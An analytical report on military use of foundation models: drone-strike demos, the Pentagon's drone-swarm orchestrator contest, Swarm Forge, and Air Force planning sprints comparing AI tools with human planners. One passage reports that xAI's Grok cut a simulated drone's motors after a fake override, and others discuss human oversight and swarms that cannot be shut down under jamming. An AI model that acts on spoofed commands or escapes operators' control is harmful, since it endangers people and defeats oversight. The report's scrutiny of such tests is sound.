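Scout AI has since raised $100 million. Breaking Defense reported that the Army had awarded Scout AI and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI, a total of $15.5 million to put their driving software into Infantry Support Vehicles for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. An Army evaluation should be more informative than a company's film, but this one covers driving, not strikes. The Army's project manager called the software "commercial autonomy", which could mean a foundation model or something older.

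The German defense company Helsing and the French AI developer Mistral announced in February 2025 that they would jointly develop vision-language-action models for military use. The announcement shows that a defense company and a leading model developer were willing to pursue the design with the fewest checks between the model and the machine, but it provides no evidence about performance.

### What a successful showing is worth

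Scout AI's strike showed that current models can turn a plain-language order into an explosion, through several machines, at least once. It provides almost no evidence of how often the system fails.

A drone system that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A system that works 95% of the time is almost certain to do so. If the makers film ten attempts and publish only the best, viewers therefore learn almost nothing about which of the two systems they are watching. A single attempt in front of witnesses distinguishes them much better, because the good system passes 95% of the time and the bad one 20%.

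Anduril's flight was closer to the second case, although the company still picked the task. There is no sign that Scout AI filmed many failures before its successful strike, but its press release doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters more than the film.

The companies' best reply is that frequent flights let them find and fix failures, including those a simulator misses. Salmon told Axios that Anduril tests with real aircraft because it is faster, and that simulation "will get you very little in the long run", especially once the software has to work with real hardware. Because Anduril doesn't share its range, its engineers can change something and fly again within hours or days instead of weeks. By September 2024 the company had made more than 200 live flights and run 40,000 simulations, which can cover more situations. Its engineering director, Spencer Fishman, wanted many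 more simulations, to try up to ten attackers from a hundred directions and learn which cases fail.

Scout AI makes a similar case for training in the field. It runs autonomous all-terrain vehicles on hillside trails at a military base in central California. OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war* reports that Collin Otis, the company's technology chief, compares the approach to recruiting soldiers, who arrive at 18 or older with a general education and then learn to fight. The existing language model corresponds to that general education. The company plans to use Fury for logistics first and weapons soon afterwards.

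This is a strong argument for testing early, and the academic results also support it, since OpenFlyV2, which had trained without real flights, failed on more than half of the real flights it attempted. It is a weaker argument for fielding early, because a company can fly hundreds of times and still have an unreliable product. Frequent testing also produces the record that outsiders would need. A company that has made 200 flights could publish how many went wrong and why, but Anduril told the visiting reporters about the number of flights.

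### The $100 million orchestrator contest

The Pentagon's contest for orchestrators could in principle fill this gap. DIU launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on January 13, 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a unit under US Special Operations Command. Companies had until January 25 to apply for a share of up to $100 million. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads DAWG, wanted troops to be able to give orders in plain language, stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus.

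Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains how the challenge went beyond earlier efforts. DAWG took over from Replicator, a program to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, which missed a delivery goal in August 2025. Even if the drones had arrived on time, commanders could not have spared a soldier to fly each one. The Navy had held events with many vehicles for over a decade, but one used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and the drones in another followed choreographed movements.

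DIU chose the contest's companies before the first sprint (a short round of development that ends with a task), and no others could join later. Each sprint covers a harder part of the problem, and a company that doesn't complete one is eliminated. Emil Michael, the acting director of DIU, promised that companies would work beside operators and prove their software in an operational environment. He said those that deliver would go straight to follow-on contracts, and DIU would move on from those that can't.

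Katrina Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* described a contest with five phases over six months. The first phase involved only software and focused on understanding orders. Live vehicles came later, and further phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination", which presumably covers a drone's whole flight up to the strike. A defense official had said at the contest's launch that the work would directly affect the systems' lethality.

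Completing five rounds would be better evidence than a film, but how much better depends on the number of runs in each round, which DIU's launch announcement doesn't give. If each round were a single run, a system that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With five equally good entrants, the chance that at least one would finish is about 86%, so the Pentagon could end up with a winner that fails one order in five.

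The Pentagon didn't announce the entrants. Most of what is public about them comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people and documents its reporters had reviewed. The best-known entrants are AI laboratories, which set quite different limits on their own participation.

OpenAI took the narrowest role, as part of bids by two defense technology companies, one of them Applied Intuition. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Manson reported that some defense officials wanted the same limit for all the entrants. They were alarmed by the thought of generative AI controlling the drones' behavior, or turning speech into operational decisions without a human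 in the loop.

Limiting the model to translation is useful, but translation is riskier than it sounds. If an officer orders drones to wait unless a threat crosses Line Bravo, and the model drops the condition, the drones may keep waiting after the enemy crosses the line or attack before it does. The limit is also hard for OpenAI to enforce. A spokesperson said that the bids used the company's open-source technology. A partner that holds a model's weights can run it without OpenAI seeing what it does, so the limit depends on the terms of the bid, OpenAI's usage policy and the partner's good faith.

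SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, by contrast, expected to work on the entire project together. Elon Musk, who founded both, signed a 2015 open letter warning against autonomous weapons. In the DroneServer trials, xAI's Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, cut a simulated drone's motors after a fake override. Nobody has disclosed which model xAI entered in the contest, but the organizers would do well to repeat that test, since they let one company supply everything from the voice interface to the strike.

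Google and Palantir were among the companies that the Pentagon picked for its drone swarm contest. Google told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing and officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints Bloomberg's report. According to records that Bloomberg reviewed, the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, and several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. A Google spokesperson said that the company had decided not to pursue a bid so that it could focus on work where its models were most effective, and didn't address questions about the review.

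Anthropic applied to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but was not selected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company submitted its proposal during tense negotiations with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic would have used Claude to translate a commander's orders and coordinate the fleet, which is more than OpenAI offered. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* adds that Claude would have had no part in autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and that people could have monitored the swarm and shut it down. Anthropic judged that this stayed within its ban on fully autonomous weapons. That seems right as long as operators can communicate with the swarm, but they could not shut it down if an enemy jammed the connection.

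On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which restates the announcement, gives no performance figures, such as how many vehicles one operator controlled or how often the software misread an order. It also doesn't say how many companies were still competing or which sprint they had reached, names no company or model, and doesn't mention language models or voice commands. Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer who helps run the Pentagon's unmanned systems office, said the work with industry was building capabilities that cut operators' workload, but gave no measurement.

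The Pentagon promised to publish the results when the challenge is complete. The six-month contest began early in the year and should have finished over the summer, so it was apparently behind schedule, and the announcement set no new date. There are decent reasons to keep scores private while companies are still competing. The department does publish the outcomes of some other contests. In September 2026 it named the winners of the second "Gauntlet" in its Drone Dominance Program and said it would buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Outsiders would learn little about the orchestrators from a list of winners alone. More useful figures would be the number of attempts and failures at each task and how often an operator had to step in.

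### Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects that Hegseth ordered in January 2026, uses field events called Crucibles. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* describes the Pentagon's call for proposals. The department scheduled the first Crucible for June 22–26, 2026, planned to hold one every quarter, and wanted swarms that could move to operational units within 90 days. Each team had to fly at least four drones at once, using drones and software from more than one vendor. The swarms were to complete whole missions by themselves, such as reconnaissance or finding and destroying a target, with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command". DefenseScoop's account of the call does not explain what a commander must do to exercise meaningful command.

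It also leaves open whether the swarms need a foundation model. It calls for AI agents that divide roles among the drones, which either a language model or older planning software could do. For recognizing targets it calls for models with multiple classes, which sounds like narrow vision software. Operators should be able to change the classes and the confidence thresholds during a mission. That would help when the enemy introduces a new vehicle, but it complicates testing. Lowering the threshold makes the software report more real targets and more false ones, so an error rate measured at one setting doesn't apply at another.

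The conditions are more demanding than in the company demonstrations, because the department wants swarms that can navigate and communicate under jamming and without GPS. It had not yet reached that goal in January 2026, when a drone from a swarm blew up an inflatable tank in a demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida. The demonstration was part of an exercise that officials called the first of its kind on American soil. In Ukraine, inflatable tanks are used as decoys to draw such strikes.

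Five days is also a short time to measure reliability. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 flawless runs, or 60 a day for each team, which a team flying four or more drones against jamming is unlikely to manage. Quarterly events could add up to a decent sample if the software stayed the same between them, but companies will keep changing it, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. Many of the combined runs would therefore come from versions no longer in use.

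## Air Force experiments comparing AI tools with human planners

The Pentagon has not yet published scores from its orchestrator contest, but the Air Force has released some scores from its experiments with planning software. Since April 2025 it has held two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers build tools that recommend which aircraft, weapons and supporting units to use, and a person makes the final decisions. Military crews solve similar simulated problems with and without the tools.

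The best-known result came from the third event, in September 2025. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison favored the software in several ways, most of which the colonel in charge has acknowledged.

### How the sprints work

The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) Cross-Functional Team, an Air Force group, leads the series. It works with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), whose human performance specialists collect data on the crews, and with the 805th Combat Training Squadron, an experimental unit. Vendors therefore don't score their own products, which makes the results more trustworthy than a company's film. But the organizers still have a stake in the outcome, because they want to show that their way of developing command software works. Most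 of the figures come from interviews with officers and press releases by Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs staff, and were released without the underlying data.

Each event deals with one or more decisions from the Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. *Call 02 DASH* (2026), AFRL's request for proposals, presents the model as a detailed breakdown of command into separate decisions. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* gives the number as 52. The model is more like a detailed flow chart than a neural network, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described it as an AI system. A company could build a tool for any of these decisions with or without a foundation model.

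| Event | Decision the tools supported | Software teams | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable toward something on the battlefield | 4 companies, 1 military team | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon system best suits a target | 6 companies, 1 military team | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Whole courses of action, including supporting units | 6 companies, 1 military team | US, Canadian and British |
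| MASH, May 2026 | All three of these decisions in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | Positioning and sustaining forces | Several companies | US Air Force and Space Force |

In the first event, air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the ABMS team at the time, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error."

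Because the crews worked without the software first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Experimenters usually control for this by having half the crews start with the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed. It matters more for accuracy, because crews who had already fought one battle might have made fewer errors than the tools did.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

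The tools in the second event matched weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that they produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, told reporters that the crews produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

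Accounts of this event give different speed-ups. The times Claude gave differ by a factor of 120. Comparing the time per plan gives a factor of 400, the figure Breaking Defense used. Colonel John Ohlund, who now directs the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines' recommendations came 16 times faster. None of these multiples is important, but all the accounts agree that the software took seconds to do work that took people many minutes.

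The press release said the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, but Claude said its courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable." Both statements can be true if the humans also made many mistakes. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which thick cloud can hide, so the plan could fail even with the right aircraft, range and warhead. Claude said the errors were of this subtle kind, which Breaking Defense noted take more expertise to catch and correct than blatant ones.

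Claude blamed the schedule, since developers with two weeks to write the software had no time to build in all the checks. Ohlund was more specific about one vendor, saying a single change to its algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That is an estimate, not the result of a second trial. If it is right, one fault caused at least two-thirds of that vendor's invalid recommendations.

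The developers watched crews work without software before designing anything, then sat beside them during 45-minute practice simulations and changed the code in response to their comments. Some developers ran through the simulation themselves while airmen explained what to consider. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that this taught the vendors to "speak the language" of the crews. Working this closely with crews is a sensible way to build software, but it also gave the developers a good idea of what the final runs would contain. Even so, Mohan said the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

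### What ten plans mean for the person checking them

Claude expects that humans will have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. Suppose a tool proposes ten plans, each with a 70% chance of being sound, independently of the others. On average, three will be bad, and the chance that all ten are sound is only about 3% (0.7^10). If each plan has a 97% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound rises to about 74% (0.97^10), so about one set in four still contains at least one bad plan.

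The speed figures leave out the time needed to check the plans. With Claude's numbers, a crew using the software has nearly 16 minutes for checking, or about 95 seconds for each of ten plans, before it falls behind a crew working by hand. If checking the weather, fuel and air defenses took three minutes per plan, all ten would take half an hour, longer than people took to write three plans themselves. The crew using the software would have more plans, but a commander in a hurry might prefer three good ones sooner.

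However, the commander usually needs only one plan that works, so an officer can check the list from the top and stop at the first sound plan. This takes an average of 1.4 checks if 70% of the plans are valid (1/0.7) and 1.03 if 97% are. At three minutes a check, an officer using even the weaker tool would find a sound plan in under five minutes on average. The software could therefore save a lot of time even if nearly a third of its plans were wrong, provided that the officer notices every mistake and the tool doesn't list its worst plans first. The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations, but the Air Force hasn't published how often the top-ranked one was sound. That figure would probably be more useful to a commander than the number of options.

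Officers won't notice every mistake, especially subtle ones. If they catch 80% of the flawed plans and approve all the sound ones, about 8% of the plans they approve from the weaker tool will be flawed (0.06/0.76), compared with about 0.6% from the stronger one. But an officer who sees only one bad plan in every 33 from the stronger tool may well start to check less carefully.

The assumption of independent errors is also too generous in one way, because errors can share a cause. Software that ignores cloud may produce ten sound plans on a clear day and mostly useless ones on an overcast day. If 70% of plans are valid and errors are independent, the chance that all ten plans fail is about 6 in a million (0.3^10). If all the errors come from one shared cause, that chance could be as high as 30%. The commander would then have much less choice than ten plans appear to offer. However, an officer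 who finds the fault in one plan knows what to look for in the rest.

The amount of checking left to people also depends on what the Air Force means by human control. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said that a human in the loop helps build the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritized, and makes "some final decisions." This definition of "on the loop" gives the person a larger role than usual, but someone who sees only the top of a sorted list can't easily tell what the software left off it.

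### 97 percent against 48

The third event required whole courses of action, which for a bomber might have to include its route, refueling, jamming and the suppression of enemy air defenses. Six companies and one military team built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem. Some problems were familiar, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

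Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that the Air Force judged 97% of those from the best tool viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. The gap in quality was much bigger than in the first two events, where the tools and humans had about the same error rates.

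Ohlund explained the result's limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The participants were mostly trained and experienced in air operations, but the organizers deliberately gave them problems that also involved space, ships and electronic warfare, and an hour to solve them. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. The battle managers in DASH 2 had the same difficulty. One of them, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that the event had exposed a lack of training in using the other services' systems.

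The data was also unfamiliar because the experiment used unclassified approximations, while operators normally work on classified networks with real figures for weapons and sensors. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, from the commander's general intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

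People at the company that built the best tool had also done a lot of work to prepare the data. According to Ohlund, they had normalized all of it, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The tool's 97% score therefore reflects both the software and that preparation, most of which presumably took place before the one-hour clock started. A real staff could prepare data on its own weapons in peacetime, but it would have much less time to prepare a captured document, an ally's spreadsheet or data on an unexpected enemy weapon. The DASH 3 score doesn't measure how well the tool handles such material in raw form.

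The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, and published neither the average tool's score nor the best crew's. Selecting the best tool tends to inflate its score, because a top score often reflects luck as well as quality. If seven tools were equally good, each producing sound plans 85% of the time, and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average. Choosing the best tool is reasonable if the Air Force intends to use it, but a fair estimate of its quality would require a second test on new problems.

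Sample size is probably a smaller worry, although the Air Force published no error bars or count of plans. If 29 of 30 plans were sound (97%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to almost 100%. If 12 of 25 were sound (48%), it would run from about 28% to 69%. Those intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap even with samples this small. But plans for the same problem often share strengths and mistakes, so the number of separate problems matters more than the number of plans.

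Weather is the most awkward omission because in DASH 2 software had recommended an infrared weapon without checking the cloud over the target. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers announced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand, a method known as white carding. Ohlund told Henley that weather wasn't a primary focus. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron, told SIGNAL Media that bringing it in was important, and described it as something for the crew to discuss and work around. Announcing an airfield closure is a good test of whether a planner can reroute aircraft, but it doesn't test whether software checks for cloud before recommending a weapon, so the 97% score doesn't show that developers had fixed the DASH 2 error.

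### Why the Air Force designed it this way

Ohlund went beyond familiar air operations because ABMS is supposed to connect the Air and Space Forces and eventually all the services, so tools that handle only those operations would be of limited use. He kept the experiments unclassified because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, and because this allowed six companies and Canadian and British operators to take part. He added time pressure because people in a real battle don't sit waiting for a problem to solve.

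These are good reasons for an experiment meant to teach developers and the Air Force what such software needs to do. It wasn't a fair contest between people and machines, but that purpose didn't require one. The result supports the narrower but useful claim that software with well-prepared data can beat tired people who have an hour to apply 20 pages of unfamiliar information outside their specialty. Staff officers are in that position fairly often in real wars. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about how software compares with specialists who know their own systems and work with real data.

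The comparison also doesn't measure what happens when the data is wrong, because the tools and the people all worked from figures that humans had verified. Planners in a war have to work with reports that may be late, contradictory or planted by the enemy, and none of the results the Air Force has published from 2025 include a score for planning with such reports.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that none could replace human planners. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Transformational Model sets out for producing an executable plan. If an automated tool did each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors that no one caught, all 13 steps would come out right about 67% of the time (0.97^13). People do check plans between steps, but they would then have to check the tool's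 work at every stage.

The operators' impressions were consistent with these results. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the event as a skeptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. This describes a useful assistant and is less alarming than the headline comparison, though the officer still has to find the other 20%.

### Whether the tools were language models

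The Air Force didn't name the companies in any of the three 2025 events, and it hasn't disclosed which models they used. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force asked for the DASH 2 companies to remain anonymous. The available clues about the models conflict.

Several details suggest that some of the tools used language models. Breaking Defense described the DASH 1 tools as "agentic AI". The DASH 2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which language models do easily. After DASH 3, Ohlund warned about language models that may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms, which suggests that at least one company had used one.

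Other clues suggest more conventional programs. Developers have used optimization software for decades, and working through 300 combinations of aircraft and weapons for every problem is an ordinary job for it. The single algorithm change that would have fixed one DASH 2 tool also sounds like a correction to hand-written rules. AFRL's request for proposals refers to "AI/automation", which covers nearly anything. A tool could also combine both approaches, using a language model to interpret the commander's intent and a conventional program to search for plans that satisfy it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 97% came from a foundation model, a conventional optimizer or a mixture.

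This also affects how to read Ohlund's statement that the team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. Conventional software doesn't hallucinate in the usual sense, so the statement may be trivial for some of the tools. For a language model it would be an achievement, although basing answers on a small, verified set of data is a known way to reduce hallucinations. A plan without hallucinations can still be wrong, for example by sending an aircraft without enough fuel, and about 3% of the best tool's plans failed the Air Force's standard.

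### Workable plans and winning plans

The Air Force's standard, "viable and tactically valid," measures whether a plan could work, not whether it would beat an enemy who reacts to it. The DASH series aims for decision advantage, which the Pentagon defines as consistently making better and timelier decisions than the adversary. The published DASH figures cover speed and validity but not battle outcomes.

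An earlier Army experiment tried to measure how well a model's plans worked. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks (2024), a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, used a large language model to write courses of action, so a foundation model was clearly involved in this case. The prompt contained excerpts from military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. The model wrote initial plans within seconds, and a commander could review them and request revisions. Goecks then played out the plans in a militarized version of the strategy game StarCraft II and compared the model's performance with that of an expert human and of reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error.

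Unlike a panel of graders, a game of this kind tests a plan against an enemy that moves, and the result doesn't depend on someone's opinion of what a good plan looks like. But the game is less realistic, since a plan that exploits the rules of StarCraft might be absurd in a real battle. COA-GPT also dates from early 2024, and today's language models are far better, so the study is useful mainly as an example of method. In a stronger version of DASH, experts would grade the plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and the same plans would then be played out against an opponent.

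### MASH and the July 2026 sprint

The Air Force's next event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) in May 2026, was larger and chained together the three decisions from 2025. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose the weapons or systems for it, and a third added the supporting units and timing. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how tools from different companies worked in the same chain by exchanging data through software that AFRL built. AFRL calls this software an orchestrator, but it connects programs for planners and doesn't command a swarm.

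A mistake by one tool in the chain carries over to the next, so the most valuable figures from MASH would be the share of finished plans that were valid and the share of valid outputs at each stage. The Air Force hasn't released either.

Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, estimated that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time, or one roughly every ten minutes. That would be a big improvement if it holds up, but the week of practice may also have helped. Sochia called the options accurate but gave no error rate. Elizabeth Frost, who led AFRL's part of the event, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week, also without giving figures.

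In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that the first trends resembled the earlier successes, with much faster decisions and more options. The crews in MASH both used the tools and evaluated them as experts, looking for flaws in their logic, while the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement works well for finding faults quickly but less well for measuring a fixed product, because the software may change between runs.

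Another sprint followed in July 2026. Its official subject was a decision called "Posture and Sustain Assets", according to G2Xchange (2026), a site that tracks government contracts. Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, also mentions tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Sweetspot (2026), another contract-tracking site, lists a maximum of $36,000 per award and an estimated total of $216,000, enough for six companies at the maximum. Vendors had to bring their own computers. Results from prototypes built this cheaply may well understate what the same companies could produce with a year and a larger budget.

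The July event was better designed in some respects. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that AFRL software measured baseline runs and runs with the vendors' tools in real time, and showed the crews and developers the figures for each trial. The rules of engagement also changed mid-fight, which is closer to unscripted conditions than anything the Air Force described in 2025. Frost said that quantitative data supported the operators' conclusions, but the Air Force published none of it. It released no times, validity rates or comparison between the baseline runs and the runs with AI tools.

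Later experiments may be harder to score. Ohlund said that the July experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, and that future ones will too. The Air Force wants to give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These resemble war much more closely than matching a weapon to a target does, but graders can't mark the answers simply as valid or invalid.

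## Exercises and everyday staff use

In the Air Force experiments, evaluators timed the crews and graded their plans. Most military staff who use foundation models are not evaluated this way, so the evidence from exercises and offices consists mainly of what users, commanders and suppliers have told reporters and Congress. Users can describe things that scores leave out, such as which jobs they give a model and what they check afterwards, but they are much less able to say how often the model was wrong.

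### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about AI and staff numbers concerns mostly older technology. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began practicing with Maven in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's CSET studied the exercises in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) and concluded that the corps, with about 20 people, could direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had about 2,000 more.

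That compares an exercise with a war. The staff in 2003 faced an enemy who moved, hid and shot back, and the staff had much worse networks. Probasco's study is also largely about soldiers and company engineers improving the software together, so the saving can't all be credited to AI. The part of Maven that recognized objects was narrow vision software, not a foundation model.

Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These rates are a useful baseline for narrow models, although they leave out false alarms. A vision-language model might cope better with snow, but there seems to be no published test of one under the same conditions.

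One user told Manson that the software raised the number of targets a person could approve in an hour from 30 to 80. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, during which the person has to catch the software's mistakes.

### Intelligence summaries at sea

During 2024, about 2,500 Marines and sailors of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed around the Pacific on three ships, and their intelligence staff used a language-model tool from Vannevar Labs to go through thousands of public articles, reports and images. James O'Donnell interviewed two of the officers for MIT Technology Review in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (2025). Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarize foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used them to help write daily and weekly reports for commanders. Both found this much faster than working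 by hand, but neither gave a measured time or an error count.

Lowdon said that the staff still had to validate the sources. Reading the original article before passing on a summary catches claims that the article doesn't support, but an officer who reads every article in full saves little time. Most of the time saved comes from articles that nobody opens because their summaries made them look unimportant, so mistakes in those summaries go unnoticed. The check also works poorly for translations, since an officer who can't read the original has to compare one translation with another.

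Heidy Khlaif, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related objection, telling O'Donnell that when a conclusion rests on thousands of documents, a person can't realistically check them all to find out whether the model was wrong. The officers' practice therefore protects a commander better against a false sentence about one article than against a false impression of a whole country's press.

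### Thunderforge

The planning project Thunderforge was meant to take over a larger share of staff work. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the Pentagon asked for software that could summarize large volumes of planning material, find patterns in it, and draft operations plans and orders. The software would then play out alternative courses of action in automated wargames and compare their risks. The March 2025 contract covers Microsoft's language models and Scale AI's agents.

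Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* explains why planners might want this. The data for a large operation includes target locations, readiness reports, bridge load limits and spare parts stocks. Much of it sits in old, incompatible systems, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling it together. Scale AI said the tools would be "always under human oversight."

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, one of the first two customers, said in February 2025 that his headquarters was already using a large language model, which he called "not a replacement for human decisions," according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. In May the command prepared to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. Staff would combine existing reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents,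 which would use simulations to assess courses of action, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Stephenson wanted AI to eventually help staff understand how a fight was going.

Pacific Sentry helps certify the command's component forces as ready for combat, so it is a more serious setting than a sales demonstration. But Stephenson spoke the week before that half of the exercise began. Neither the command nor the companies seem to have published an account of how it went, and no planner has publicly described the agents' mistakes.

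In January 2026, ten months after the contract, Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) said that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (Scale AI, 2026), a longer company paper from the same month, described the planning system as still in development. By July, *The Agentic Coalition* (Scale AI, 2026) told European governments that agentic systems were already working in American commands, but left the operational evidence to later papers. These statements are compatible if the agents in service mostly summarize and draft. But the simulations were the more ambitious half of the project and would do the most to show whether a plan is good.

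The company has also changed its emphasis on oversight. Tadross and Jonker want commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop," because they think people who review every piece of data create a fatal bottleneck. Under their proposal, the commander sets the aim and chooses between finished options. This is reasonable for commanders, who never read every report anyway, but riskier if it also applies to their staff, because then nobody may have read the material behind the options.

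The only performance figure appeared in fall 2026, in publicity for a Scale AI eBook. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America of an item in Breaking Defense, reports a test of planning teams by a leading defense research organization. It says the teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work that was at least as good. Most claims about staff software lack control groups, and a 36% gain is modest enough to be believable. However, the summary doesn't name the organization, give the number of teams, or make clear whether they used Thunderforge.

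Mission analysis, in which the staff work out what their orders require and what resources they have, is also only one stage of planning. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, advertises a 36% cut in total strategic and operational planning time. If mission analysis takes a quarter of that time, a 36% cut in that stage would shorten planning by 9%. The publicity also claims that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. That might be the more valuable gain, as long as someone who knows the forces involved checks the scenario before anyone trusts its results.

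### GenAI.mil

Far more people have used GenAI.mil, the website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It appeared on their computers on December 9, 2025, with an unexpected pop-up message that made people in one Army office wonder whether they had been hacked. Hegseth told everyone to start using it immediately and to use AI every working day. The first model available was a government version of Google's Gemini.

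DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* collected reactions from the site's first days, mostly from people who spoke anonymously. An infantry corporal wrote an outline of standard procedures, told the model exactly what they should achieve, and got back a draft that included points the corporal hadn't considered. Superiors praised the result. A reservist found the site's 60-day training plans acceptable, though they lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some filler. Others used it for award nominations, emails, performance reviews and writing orders.

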